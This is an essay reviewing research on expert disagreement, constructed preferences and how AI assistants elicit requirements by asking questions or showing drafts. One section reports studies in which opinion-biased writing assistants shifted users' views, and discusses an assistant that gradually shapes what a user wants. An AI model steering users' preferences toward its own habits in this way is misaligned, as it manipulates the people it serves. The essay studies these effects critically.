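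Researchers seldom ask the same expert to judge the same case twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's answer met a given criterion. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Only 2.4% of the variation in judgements came from some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% came from differences between criteria. The other 81.8% was unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the unexplained variation came from settled differences of opinion and how much from physicians being inconsistent with themselves.

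Much of the disagreement between experts could come from individual experts being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), the pathologists repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Missing information can also produce disagreement. The HealthBench physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the patient's request left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. This difference explains only about 3% of the variation, but an assistant can easily act on it by asking two experts what each assumed before concluding that they have different standards.

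More precise criteria can increase agreement without improving the verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarified rubrics made language-model judges agree more with one another but not with people. A single judge can also be consistent but wrong. GPT-5 mini, the grader in the *Rubricon* experiments, gave the same verdict on 97% of criteria across repeated runs, yet its agreement with experts had a kappa of only 0.58.

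### What to do when the disagreement is real

The officer could choose one accountant and follow her criteria. The assistant would have a single set of verdicts to learn from, and everyone would know who is responsible for the result. This suits cases where one person must sign off on the work anyway. But her personal preferences would become requirements. An assistant that followed the first maths teacher would not explain what the discriminant does, and the pupil's next teacher might want that explanation.

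Keeping a separate specification for each expert avoids having to choose between them. The assistant could write one summary for the foundation's treasurer and another for the trustees who visit projects, with little extra work. This doesn't help if everyone must discuss the same summary, and each specification needs its own verdicts. It is also more useful in fields where experts disagree more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts choose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Agreement beyond chance was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts, though some of that difference may be noise.

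Benchmark designers often keep only the criteria that experts share. Zhang and colleagues did this in *RubricBench*, and ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) goes further by excluding tasks that rest on subjective preference. Shared criteria make a good minimum standard because each has broad support. But they leave out what the experts dispute, so a summary could meet all of them and still be unacceptable to both accountants, for different reasons.

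Agreeing on the criteria also doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) compares a travel answer that gives two options with costs and a concise one that makes a single recommendation. A rubric that rewards both detail and brevity without ranking them doesn't determine which answer is better. A language-model judge may choose one anyway and leave no record of the trade-off. A practical compromise is to treat the criteria the experts share as a minimum and name one person to settle the rest.

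Averaging or voting works well against noise. Pairs of the 80 speech raters agreed poorly, but the average of all their ratings had almost no random error. When experts hold different standards, though, an average may describe a standard that none of them holds. If half the trustees want no discussion of risks and half want a full paragraph, a single sentence on risks may please none of them.

Adding up scores across criteria can hide disagreement too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers using a 100-point rubric gave machine-written essays higher totals on average than students' essays. The advantage came from formal features and organisation. The students' essays did at least as well on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on those criteria.

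Majority voting has another problem, called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three trustees accept a summary only if it is both clear and fair.

| | Clear? | Fair? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee A | yes | yes | yes |
| Trustee B | yes | no | no |
| Trustee C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most of the trustees find the summary clear and most find it fair, so it passes if they vote on each criterion separately. But two of the three would reject it if they voted on the summary as a whole. The officer should decide before the vote whether the trustees will vote on the criteria or on the summary itself.

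## Does a preference exist before a candidate is shown?

Voting, averaging and naming one expert to decide all assume that each person already has a standard. The grants officer seemed to have no standard for risks until a draft included them. If she comes to prefer summaries that discuss risks, she may have wanted this all along without realising it, or she may have formed the preference by reading the drafts. A preference she already had should still hold for next month's summaries, but if she formed it while reading, different drafts might have led her to the opposite preference, and the assistant has helped to create the standard it is supposed to meet.

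Psychologists and economists have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using gambles and prices.

### Construction and discovery

The argument that people construct their preferences began with experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic starts from a principle called *procedure invariance*. If a person has a settled ranking of the options, any two equivalent ways of asking about it should produce the same ranking, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale agree about which of two objects is heavier. But in experiments, equivalent questions often produce different rankings. The differences are systematic because each form of question draws attention to different features of the options. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering rather than read it off a "master list".

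He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. His argument gives no reason to think the grants officer made up her wish to see the sum requested near the top. The argument fits her uncertainty about risks much better.

The economist Charles Plott took the opposite view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), where he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*. As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott argued that people have coherent preferences from the start, but that biases in their early decisions can hide these preferences when a task is unfamiliar. With enough incentive and experience, people arrive at considered choices that reflect their underlying preferences. On this view, an inconsistent early answer is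 a mistake, and only practised choices show what someone wants.

Both sides therefore expect shaky verdicts at first, but they disagree about what practice does. *Preference Discovery* distinguishes two things a person might be learning, using terms from Braga and Starmer's *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005). *Institutional learning* is learning how the task works. The officer might reject drafts too freely in her first week because she doesn't realise that each rejection triggers a complete rewrite. *Value learning* is learning about one's own tastes. She might find after two trustees' meetings that she is glad to have had the risks in writing. Only value learning bears on whether her preference existed beforehand.

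Daniel Kahneman objected in 1996 that Plott treated rationality as "latent" whenever behaviour did not show it, and used psychology only to explain mistakes. He compared this with a theory of vision that explains illusions but takes accurate sight for granted. People use blur as a cue to distance, which makes them overestimate distances in fog but helps them judge correctly at other times. If judgements of drafts work the same way, nobody can separate the officer's true preferences from errors just by noting which verdicts look odd.

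### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran their best-known demonstration in 1973 at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Each player chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

| Bet | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of 24 chips |
| $ bet | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of 5 chips |

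Both bets are worth nine chips on average, since (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9. Players chose the two about equally often. However, they set a higher selling price on the $ bet about 88% of the time, and 87% of the players who had chosen the P bet priced the $ bet higher.

According to Slovic, people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough, so they end up with a higher price when they start from 79 chips than from 12. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. A later experiment replaced some of the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which aren't measured on the same scale as prices. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, which supports this explanation.

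The inconsistency can cost a player money. Suppose she prefers the P bet but values it at 9 chips and the $ bet at 12. An experimenter could sell her the $ bet for 12 chips, let her swap it for the P bet, and buy that back for 9. She would then have no bet and 3 fewer chips than she started with, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

In 1979 Plott and David Grether tried to eliminate these reversals. They listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work, including the possibility that people behave differently around psychologists, and designed experiments to avoid those flaws. The reversals persisted. In the 1990s other researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Sugden and his colleagues then tested the discovered preference hypothesis on related anomalies and found that these often persisted after repeated practice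 with real money at stake.

Even when practice makes people's choices more consistent, it may not have uncovered a preference they already had. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported in 2003 on an effect they called *shaping*, in which people bidding in repeated auctions tended to move their bids towards the last price they had seen. This makes the bids more alike, which an observer could easily mistake for people discovering their preferences.

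Van de Kuilen and Wakker found in 2006 that people who repeatedly made the same kind of risky choice became more consistent only if they saw how their gambles turned out. The officer gets little such feedback while she judges drafts. She sees the paragraph on risks straight away but learns whether it helped only when the trustees meet, so several rounds of revision in one afternoon are not the kind of practice Plott meant.

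The form of the question also affects which criterion counts most. In one study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that made the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. People give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to equal the other. If the same holds for drafts, the officer might pick one draft in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score, without having changed her mind.

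### Prices from arbitrary numbers

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec went further in 2003 by using a starting number that had nothing to do with the goods. They asked 55 business students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price, say whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then state the most they would pay. Students with digits in the lowest fifth offered an average of about $16 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered about $56.

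The students ranked the items much more consistently than they priced them. Nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a rare wine above an ordinary one. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. Similarly, a user may firmly prefer shorter summaries to longer ones but get her idea of how long is too long from the first draft she happened to read.

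In the second experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would accept to listen to more of it. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap lasted through repeated trials.

Replications have found weaker effects. In 2010, Bergman and colleagues found a significant effect on prices for consumer goods, though it was weaker among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects in 2012, and when Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found a moderate average effect across 53 studies. An irrelevant number can evidently change the price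 people put on something, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor estimate of how much.

Unlike a social security number, a draft used as a starting point contains information about what is possible, so a user who moves towards it may be learning something.

### Three tests

The simplest test is to have the officer judge the same draft again later, as in the retest for the two trustees. If she repeats her verdict, she has a criterion now, but she may have acquired it when she first saw the draft, so a stable verdict can't show that her preference existed before then. In the noise experiment, people were consistent from trial to trial, yet the first number they considered still affected what they asked for.

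A better test is for the assistant to show the same drafts in different orders and check whether the favourite changes. If the first draft tends to win whatever it contains, the order is producing part of the preference. In 2009, Mantonakis and colleagues served people several glasses of the same wine, letting them think the wines were different, and found that tasters tended to prefer the first glass. If the officer's favourite stays the same in every order, order isn't responsible for the preference, but the particular set of drafts still might be.

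The strongest of the three tests starts from different candidates and checks whether the user reaches the same result. A user can see the first draft for a task only once without having been influenced by an earlier one, so the assistant has to vary the first draft across similar tasks. Suppose it summarises 20 applications for an officer. For each feature separately, it randomly picks ten applications whose first summaries will have that feature. The officer asks for revisions to each summary until she accepts it.

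| Feature of the accepted summary | First draft had it | First draft lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum near the top | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Praise repeated as fact | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Paragraph on risks | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The officer adds the sum when it is missing and removes unearned praise when it is there, so she seems to have brought both criteria with her, even if she can't name the second. She mostly leaves the paragraph on risks as the first draft had it. She may not care about it, or the first draft may have given her a criterion. The assistant can find out by showing her the other version of a summary she has accepted. If she accepts that too, her requirements leave the detail open. If she consistently rejects whichever version she didn't see first, the first draft has shaped what she requires.

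Convergence can also occur when the user had no prior preference. If the assistant tends to drop the paragraph on risks whenever it revises a summary, the summaries from both starting points will end up without one whatever the user prefers, much as bids follow the market price. The test also assumes that the officer hasn't carried a preference over from the first few applications to the rest.

Asking people to choose repeatedly between variations works where they clearly have something in mind beforehand. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) had people choose repeatedly which of two stick figures looked more like a particular animal, such as a giraffe. Each new figure was a variation on an earlier choice. Sequences that started from different figures ended up covering much the same range. Studies that apply the method to preferences about written drafts are harder to find.

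### What happens when researchers test preference data

Language-model developers rely on judgements from thousands of people for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will judge favourably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these judgements may not be preferences, and they checked two datasets for consistency.

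In the PRISM dataset, some people scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Their scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. One person scored a greeting and the model's routine reply three times, giving 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 inconsistent cases with identical exchanges by probable cause. They attributed 25 to *non-attitudes*, where the person had no view but answered anyway, and 14 to constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Such an answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another. These counts don't measure how common either problem is, because only inconsistent cases were sorted. The two categories also depend partly on the subject matter. Inconsistency about bland content counted as a sign of a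 non-attitude, which helps explain why all the bland cases fell into that group.

PluriHarms, the other dataset, contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. It includes three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, a person's two scores were within 15 points, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum score to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and zero to a reworded version. Three pairs are too few to give a reliable general rate, but they show that rewording a request can greatly change a person's score.

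Less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores on average, and excluding them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases results in one direction. The scale may be partly responsible, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether removing such raters would produce a better model.

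Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to keep using RLHF, but to repeat some items, vary the wording and order of others, and check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. They are concerned about variation that comes from wording or order, and about answers that have no preference behind them. They also note that consistency checks can't detect when people interpret a question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look perfectly reliable.

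### How candidates shape what people want

When preferences are elicited by showing candidates, the choice of candidates can narrow what the user goes on to ask for. Designers have studied a version of this since *Design Fixation* (1991), in which David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students and professional engineers to design objects such as a bicycle rack for a car or a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants also received a sketch of an existing design. They used more of its features than the others did, including faults that the instructions had told them to avoid, but produced about as many designs.

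Fixation varies with the people and the examples. Purcell and Gero reported in 1996 that mechanical engineers were more prone to it than industrial designers. A 2015 review of 43 studies by Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan found that examples narrowed the range of ideas people explored but could also improve the ideas within that range. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people to sketch ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to an initial example and came up with fewer and less varied ideas than those who worked without help.

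These participants were producing designs, whereas the officer is judging summaries. Her task becomes more like theirs when she writes instructions for the next draft with the last one fresh in her mind. She may ask for a shorter paragraph on risks because she has just read a paragraph on risks.

Writing assistants can influence opinions as well as ideas. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. GPT-3 is now several generations old, but a follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with about 2,500 participants across two experiments, found similar shifts on other issues, including the death penalty. Warning people about the bias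 before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

A summary of a grant application is less contentious than the death penalty, and an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to promote paragraphs on risks. But the officer's views about such paragraphs are probably weaker than most people's views about the death penalty, which could make them easier to shift. Since the warnings failed, telling her "this is only one possible version" probably won't do much either.

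### Varied candidates, first sketches and random order

Showing several different candidates at once seems to make people more willing to criticise. Tohidi and colleagues (2006) had people test either one version of an interface or three versions that did the same job in different styles. People who saw only one design rated it higher and were more reluctant to criticise it than people who saw the same design among three. But seeing three designs did not make people better at suggesting improvements. Dow and colleagues (2010) had 33 people design web advertisements. Those who made several before receiving feedback produced more varied and more successful advertisements than those who received feedback after each one.

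Showing varied drafts helps only if they differ in the feature in question. If three drafts differ in tone but none mentions risks, the officer won't learn from them whether she wants risks mentioned, and she may become more confident that she has seen all the options.

Another defence is for the user to make a rough version before seeing any candidate. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that people who used a language model from the start of a writing task had fewer original ideas and less confidence in their own creativity than people who first came up with ideas alone. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing an AI system's reading of an X-ray were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong. A first attempt can therefore protect users from a candidate's influence, but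 it can also anchor them to their own initial idea.

For the officer, the sketch could be four or five lines in the order she would want to read them. It probably shouldn't list reasons, because writing down reasons changed people's judgements of jam. The sketch can't contain requirements she hasn't formed, but it records what she had in mind before she saw any drafts, so anyone can compare it with the summary she finally accepts and see what the drafts added.

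Randomising the order is the easiest defence, but it does the least for any one person. If the glasses had held different wines, random order would have given each wine the same chance of benefiting from being served first, but every taster would still have favoured one because of its position. But over many verdicts from the same officer, randomisation stops the assistant from mistaking a habit of preferring the first draft for a preference about content.

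### When construction is legitimate

None of these defences makes candidates neutral, and some researchers think neutrality is the wrong aim. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued this in 1993 about surveys that ask how much people would pay for environmental improvements such as cleaner air. People rarely have such a figure in mind, so the three researchers wanted survey designers to act as "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists. The philosopher Douglas MacLean drew a more demanding conclusion for medicine. He argued that if a doctor's explanation helps to construct what the patient wants, the doctor cannot just present the facts and leave the decision to the patient, but must consciously help form the preference without dominating it.

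A person may form a new preference from values she already holds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people compute preferences from more basic values and reasons. A person judges the options against several values, weighs those judgements against one another where she can, and then decides. On this account, the officer may have cared for years about being frank with her trustees and about not wasting their time. Her preference for a paragraph on risks is new because no draft had made her weigh the two against each other. The DiscoverLLM model of unformed intent is a similar middle position, because in it users can discover only what they were already disposed to want.

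This helps distinguish a better-informed preference from one that has merely changed. If the officer wants risks included because a draft reminded her that trustees ask about them, she can trace the new criterion to something she already valued. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some changes cannot be traced this way, because they come from drift or from adapting to what is available. They say it is not obvious which of these changes are legitimate.

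Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to say what a system may do to a person's preferences. They regard elicitation as an intervention in its own right, and hold that designers should govern a system's influence on what people come to want, since they cannot remove it. One of their conditions is *reflective endorsement*, which requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not much regret how things went. Another is *bounded influence*. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and those she would have under some baseline, such as working with a human colleague. Then

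Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step, and the sum of Δ(*t*) over all steps ≤ *B*,

where *δ* limits how fast her preferences may shift and *B* limits how far.

The second condition is needed because endorsement comes from the preferences the person has at the end, which the system has helped to form. An assistant that slowly taught the officer to like its habits would receive her full approval. But nobody can observe what she would have wanted under the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits. They present a framework and report no experiment. A sketch made before viewing any candidates, or a few summaries that the officer writes without help, would give a rough idea of the baseline.

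Kahneman thought people could often judge between their own conflicting answers. In letters that Sugden published, Kahneman describes asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one, and whether they would after losing the same amount in cash. People who answered the ticket question first often said no, then changed their minds when they reached the cash question. People who answered in the other order said yes to both. Kahneman inferred that people regarded the broader view of their money as closer to what they really wanted. With other problems, people were "dumbfounded" and could not say which answer was theirs. Kahneman called these observations informal. Sugden doubts that people's judgements about which answer is truly theirs depend any less on context than the answers do.

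That doubt is a reason to ask for endorsement more than once and away from the original drafts. A month later, after a trustees' meeting, the officer could compare two versions of an old summary, knowing which kind of draft the assistant had shown her first. If she still wants the risks included and can say what they are for, it matters little that a draft gave her the idea. Kanwal and Tran add that the safeguards should grow with the system's influence. One afternoon of drafts needs very few, but an assistant that writes every summary for three years needs more. It will have shaped what the trustees think a summary is, and no one at the foundation may remember wanting anything else.

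## When should a system ask questions, and when should it show candidates?

Every draft takes time to read and may change what the user wants, so it is often better to find something out by asking. If the assistant had asked the grants officer what her trustees look for first, she would have mentioned the sum requested and had one fewer draft to reject. But a question brings out only what the user can put into words, and the grants officer had no view on risks until she read a draft that included them.

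### Five minutes of questions

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), in which a language model interviews the user and bases each question on the earlier answers. Users can answer freely, as they can in a written brief, but GATE also responds to what they say. Older programs that choose examples for people to label respond too, but they accept only labels.

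The model generated either open questions (such as what the person's hobbies were and why), yes-or-no questions, or edge cases for the person to judge (such as an email address containing a plus sign). An edge case works much like a candidate, because the user judges something concrete, so the experiment compares asking with showing on a small scale.

The study by Li and colleagues covered three subjects, which were the online articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. They published their analysis plan in advance and recruited 388 people. Each person spent five minutes with one method and then judged a set of test cases. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 read what the person had said and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes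 and 0.2 if they said no. The main measure was how far this score rose, minute by minute, above GPT-4's score without any information about the person, so it favoured methods that drew out useful information early.

On that measure, GATE beat a user-written paragraph in 7 of 10 comparisons, and in 6 of 10 when speed didn't count. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph on all three subjects, although the sample was too small to confirm the difference for the loaf of bread. People also found these questions and the edge cases less demanding than writing. In the 2025 version by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, which has the same title, open questions did significantly better than the older methods on articles and email addresses, and about as well on the loaf of bread.

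The articles provide the clearest comparison between asking and showing, because some participants spent their five minutes labelling real news stories. Answers to open questions predicted people's choices significantly better than the labels did. A tennis fan can mention tennis in one line, but may have to label dozens of stories before seeing one about tennis.

For email addresses, edge cases were the only style in the 2023 analysis that significantly improved GPT-4's predictions over knowing nothing about the user, and the written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Most people have described their reading tastes before, but few have thought about what an email address may contain, which could explain why concrete cases helped more with email addresses.

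GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may ask better questions. The study is also limited in a way that a newer model would not fix, because every test case had a yes-or-no answer and nobody had to accept or reject a whole piece of writing. Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's views. Participants who had answered its questions said yes to the test cases about as often as those who had written a paragraph. This gives no sign that five minutes of questions pushed people in one direction, though changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

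Later work suggests that models can phrase a question as well as a trained interviewer. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o write the next question in interviews about how people find flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Raters found its questions no worse than the human interviewers' for relevance, clarity and informativeness, and better when the prompt listed common interviewer mistakes to avoid. But no interviewee answered GPT-4o's questions, so the ratings don't show what information they would have drawn out.

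### Topics that models forget to ask about

A well-phrased question does not help if it is about the wrong thing. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models find out when they interview a client who wants a website. Annotators took 101 complete website descriptions and removed about six details from each, about how visitors use the site, what it contains, or how it looks. The model could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. A simulated user was given the missing details but revealed one only when a question bore on it, so every missing detail in this experiment is an unexpressed requirement.

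The table gives results for four of the seven models, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Average turns | Use | Content | Style | All details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 48% | 46% | 1% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 31% | 23% | under 1% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 19% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 12% | under 1% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 almost always asked as many questions as it was allowed but recovered only 13% of the details, so asking more questions was not enough. Letting the models reason before each question helped them ask useful ones sooner, but it did not reliably increase how many details they recovered, and DeepSeek's total fell from 32% to 19%.

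None of the seven models recovered more than 1% of the style requirements. They didn't ask about style, and the simulated user would have described the colours and layout to any model that did, so the result doesn't show that questions can't elicit style. A short checklist of topics might have prompted the models to ask. A question about style would probably recover less from a real client than from the simulated user, because a real client may say "clean and modern" and then reject a page that is both. The models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may ask about style.

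### Spending a limited number of questions

Users won't answer questions indefinitely, so an assistant also has to decide which questions not to ask. *Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, presents SpecBench, a benchmark of 50 software projects with 80 design choices each. The assistant may ask the simulated user no more than five or ten questions, so it has to infer most of the choices from a short request and a record of the user's earlier conversations.

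Wang and colleagues also built an assistant called Buddy, which starts by drafting a specification and listing the choices that users might make differently, with four options for each. It leaves out any feature the request doesn't mention, so that the interview doesn't enlarge the project. Buddy then creates three simulated versions of the user. All three have a summary of the user's past behavior. One also has the user's full profile, another has the profile with a fifth of its entries removed at random, and the last has no profile. Buddy settles a choice without asking only if all three confidently pick the same option. From the remaining choices, it asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

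Suppose the grants officer has always accepted summaries in prose. All three versions of her would choose prose over bullet points, so Buddy wouldn't ask. If her profile says that she likes to be frank with the trustees, the version with the full profile may want the risks included while the version without one leaves them out, so Buddy would ask about risks. The rule limits questions to the choices where knowing her as an individual makes a difference. It fails when she has an unusual preference that her history doesn't show. All three versions may agree on the ordinary option, and she will learn of the choice only by noticing it in the result.

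Wang and colleagues compared Buddy with three commercial coding assistants. When the task was to predict the 80 choices, allowing up to ten questions instead of none improved predictions in 92% of cases for Buddy, 80% for Claude Code, 78% for Cursor and 61% for Gemini CLI, which stopped asking early in 17% of its runs.

In a separate task, the assistants wrote a full specification, and language models scored it from 1 to 5. Buddy averaged 4.28 and Claude Code, running on the same underlying model, averaged 4.24, a negligible difference, but Buddy asked far fewer questions. Claude Code and Cursor tended to ask as many questions as they were allowed, and the extra questions added little and sometimes made the specification worse. However, a program played every user, and Buddy's simulated versions may predict a program better than they would predict a person.

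### A simulated user who doesn't know yet

The users in SpecBench and *ReqElicitGym* already have their answers, but DiscoverLLM, the training method by Kim and colleagues, simulates a user who hasn't yet formed some of them. A language model lists the requirements that a finished piece of work, such as a story, meets. It then makes each requirement more general in steps and arranges the results in trees, with the broadest at the top. An average piece yields about 27 requirements in five or six trees. The simulated user starts the conversation knowing only a few of the broadest requirements.

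Each requirement is *undiscovered*, *emerging* or *discovered*. The user can state a discovered requirement and hint at an emerging one. If only undiscovered ones remain, she can only say that something isn't right. She cannot reach a requirement until she has discovered the one above it, so she has to discover "a pet" before she can reach "a cat".

After each response from the assistant, another model checks the requirements within the user's reach. A requirement counts as discovered at once if the response includes a draft that matches it or a specific question about it. Something related but different, such as a dog when the requirement is a cat, is a near miss and adds 0.25 to that response's score for the requirement. The program draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1 for each requirement. If the score exceeds the threshold, the requirement moves up one state and the threshold returns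 to its starting value. Otherwise the program subtracts the score from the threshold, so near misses add up over several turns.

The assistant's reward for a response is the number of newly discovered requirements, minus a penalty for length. The penalty is 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word) above 250, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a simulated grants officer knows only that a summary should have a closing paragraph. The next node down in her tree is "closes with the risks" (threshold 0.6), and the node below that is "in one sentence" (threshold 0.5).

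| Assistant's response | Effect on her requirements | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how the summary should end (40 tokens) | None, because the question is too broad | 0 |
| Shows two drafts, one ending with the timetable and one with the applicant's record (850 tokens) | Two near misses score 0.5, which is below 0.6. The threshold falls to 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Shows a draft ending with other funders' views (450 tokens) | One near miss scores 0.25, which is above 0.1. "Closes with the risks" is now emerging, and its threshold returns to 0.6 | −0.2 |
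| Shows a draft ending with a paragraph on risks (450 tokens) | "Closes with the risks" is discovered. The long paragraph is a near miss for "in one sentence", whose threshold falls to 0.25 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Asks whether one sentence on the risks would be enough (30 tokens) | "In one sentence" is discovered | 1 |

The closing question succeeds where the opening one fails because she only has to recognise the answer it contains, rather than produce an answer she doesn't have. In this model, a sufficiently specific question therefore serves the same purpose as a draft in far fewer words.

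The example also shows a weakness in the reward. After the third response, she can hint that the ending should be more cautious, and that hint leads the assistant to try the risks. Yet the third response scores −0.2, because the formula gives credit when a response completes the discovery of a requirement but none when the requirement is still emerging.

### What the training achieved

Kim and colleagues used the simulated conversations to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They tested several trained versions on new stories, articles and drawings, with five responses per conversation. The scores below are the percentages of requirements discovered, excluding those found by every system or by none. "Best rival" is the highest score among the untrained model, the same model with instructions to help the user explore and, for Llama only, CollabLLM, an earlier model trained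 mainly to ask clarifying questions.

| Task | Llama, best rival | Llama, best trained version | Qwen, best rival | Qwen, best trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Articles | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawings | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The gains are modest, and the final pieces met no more than 39% of the most specific requirements. CollabLLM did worse than the untrained Llama on all three tasks. This is weak evidence against asking questions, because the result is largely due to the simulator, whose users can't answer broad questions.

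In the story task, the untrained Qwen did nothing but revise a single draft in 91% of three-turn stretches. One trained version offered options or questions turn after turn, but scored no higher on discovery than the untrained model (34.9 against 35.2). The best version switched between revising and offering options or questions. This makes sense because some options are useful only after the user has made an earlier choice. For example, she has to settle on a pet before it is useful to offer her several cats.

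Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those using the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained version and 72% for the one with instructions. If each group had 25 people, those percentages are 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained version led the untrained one by one person. The trained version reached high ratings sooner, by the third turn. Some users said it "anticipated" what they were thinking, while others found its options "overwhelming" or too standardised.

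The study also partly tests the assumption that users never withdraw a requirement. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal in only 4 of the 75 conversations, such as a request for free verse followed by a request for rhyme. People checked only the cases that a language model had picked out as likely reversals, so the true count may be higher. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average, too short to show whether anyone would change their mind the next day.

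The other assumption is that users discover only what they were already disposed to want. These conversations can't test it, because they don't show whether a writer who adopts one of three suggested settings was already disposed to want it or came to want it because it was suggested. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users may start with no direction, and that an assistant then has more influence over what they come to want.

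### Several candidates at once, or one after another

DiscoverLLM's scoring adds 0.25 for each near miss whether the drafts arrive together or on successive turns. The simulation therefore leaves out any benefit from comparing drafts side by side.

Timing did matter to people in Dow and colleagues' advertising experiment, described earlier. Making several advertisements before getting any feedback, which they called parallel prototyping, led to more clicks, higher expert ratings and more confident designers. The researchers were concerned that a person who gets feedback on one design will keep refining it and stop considering others.

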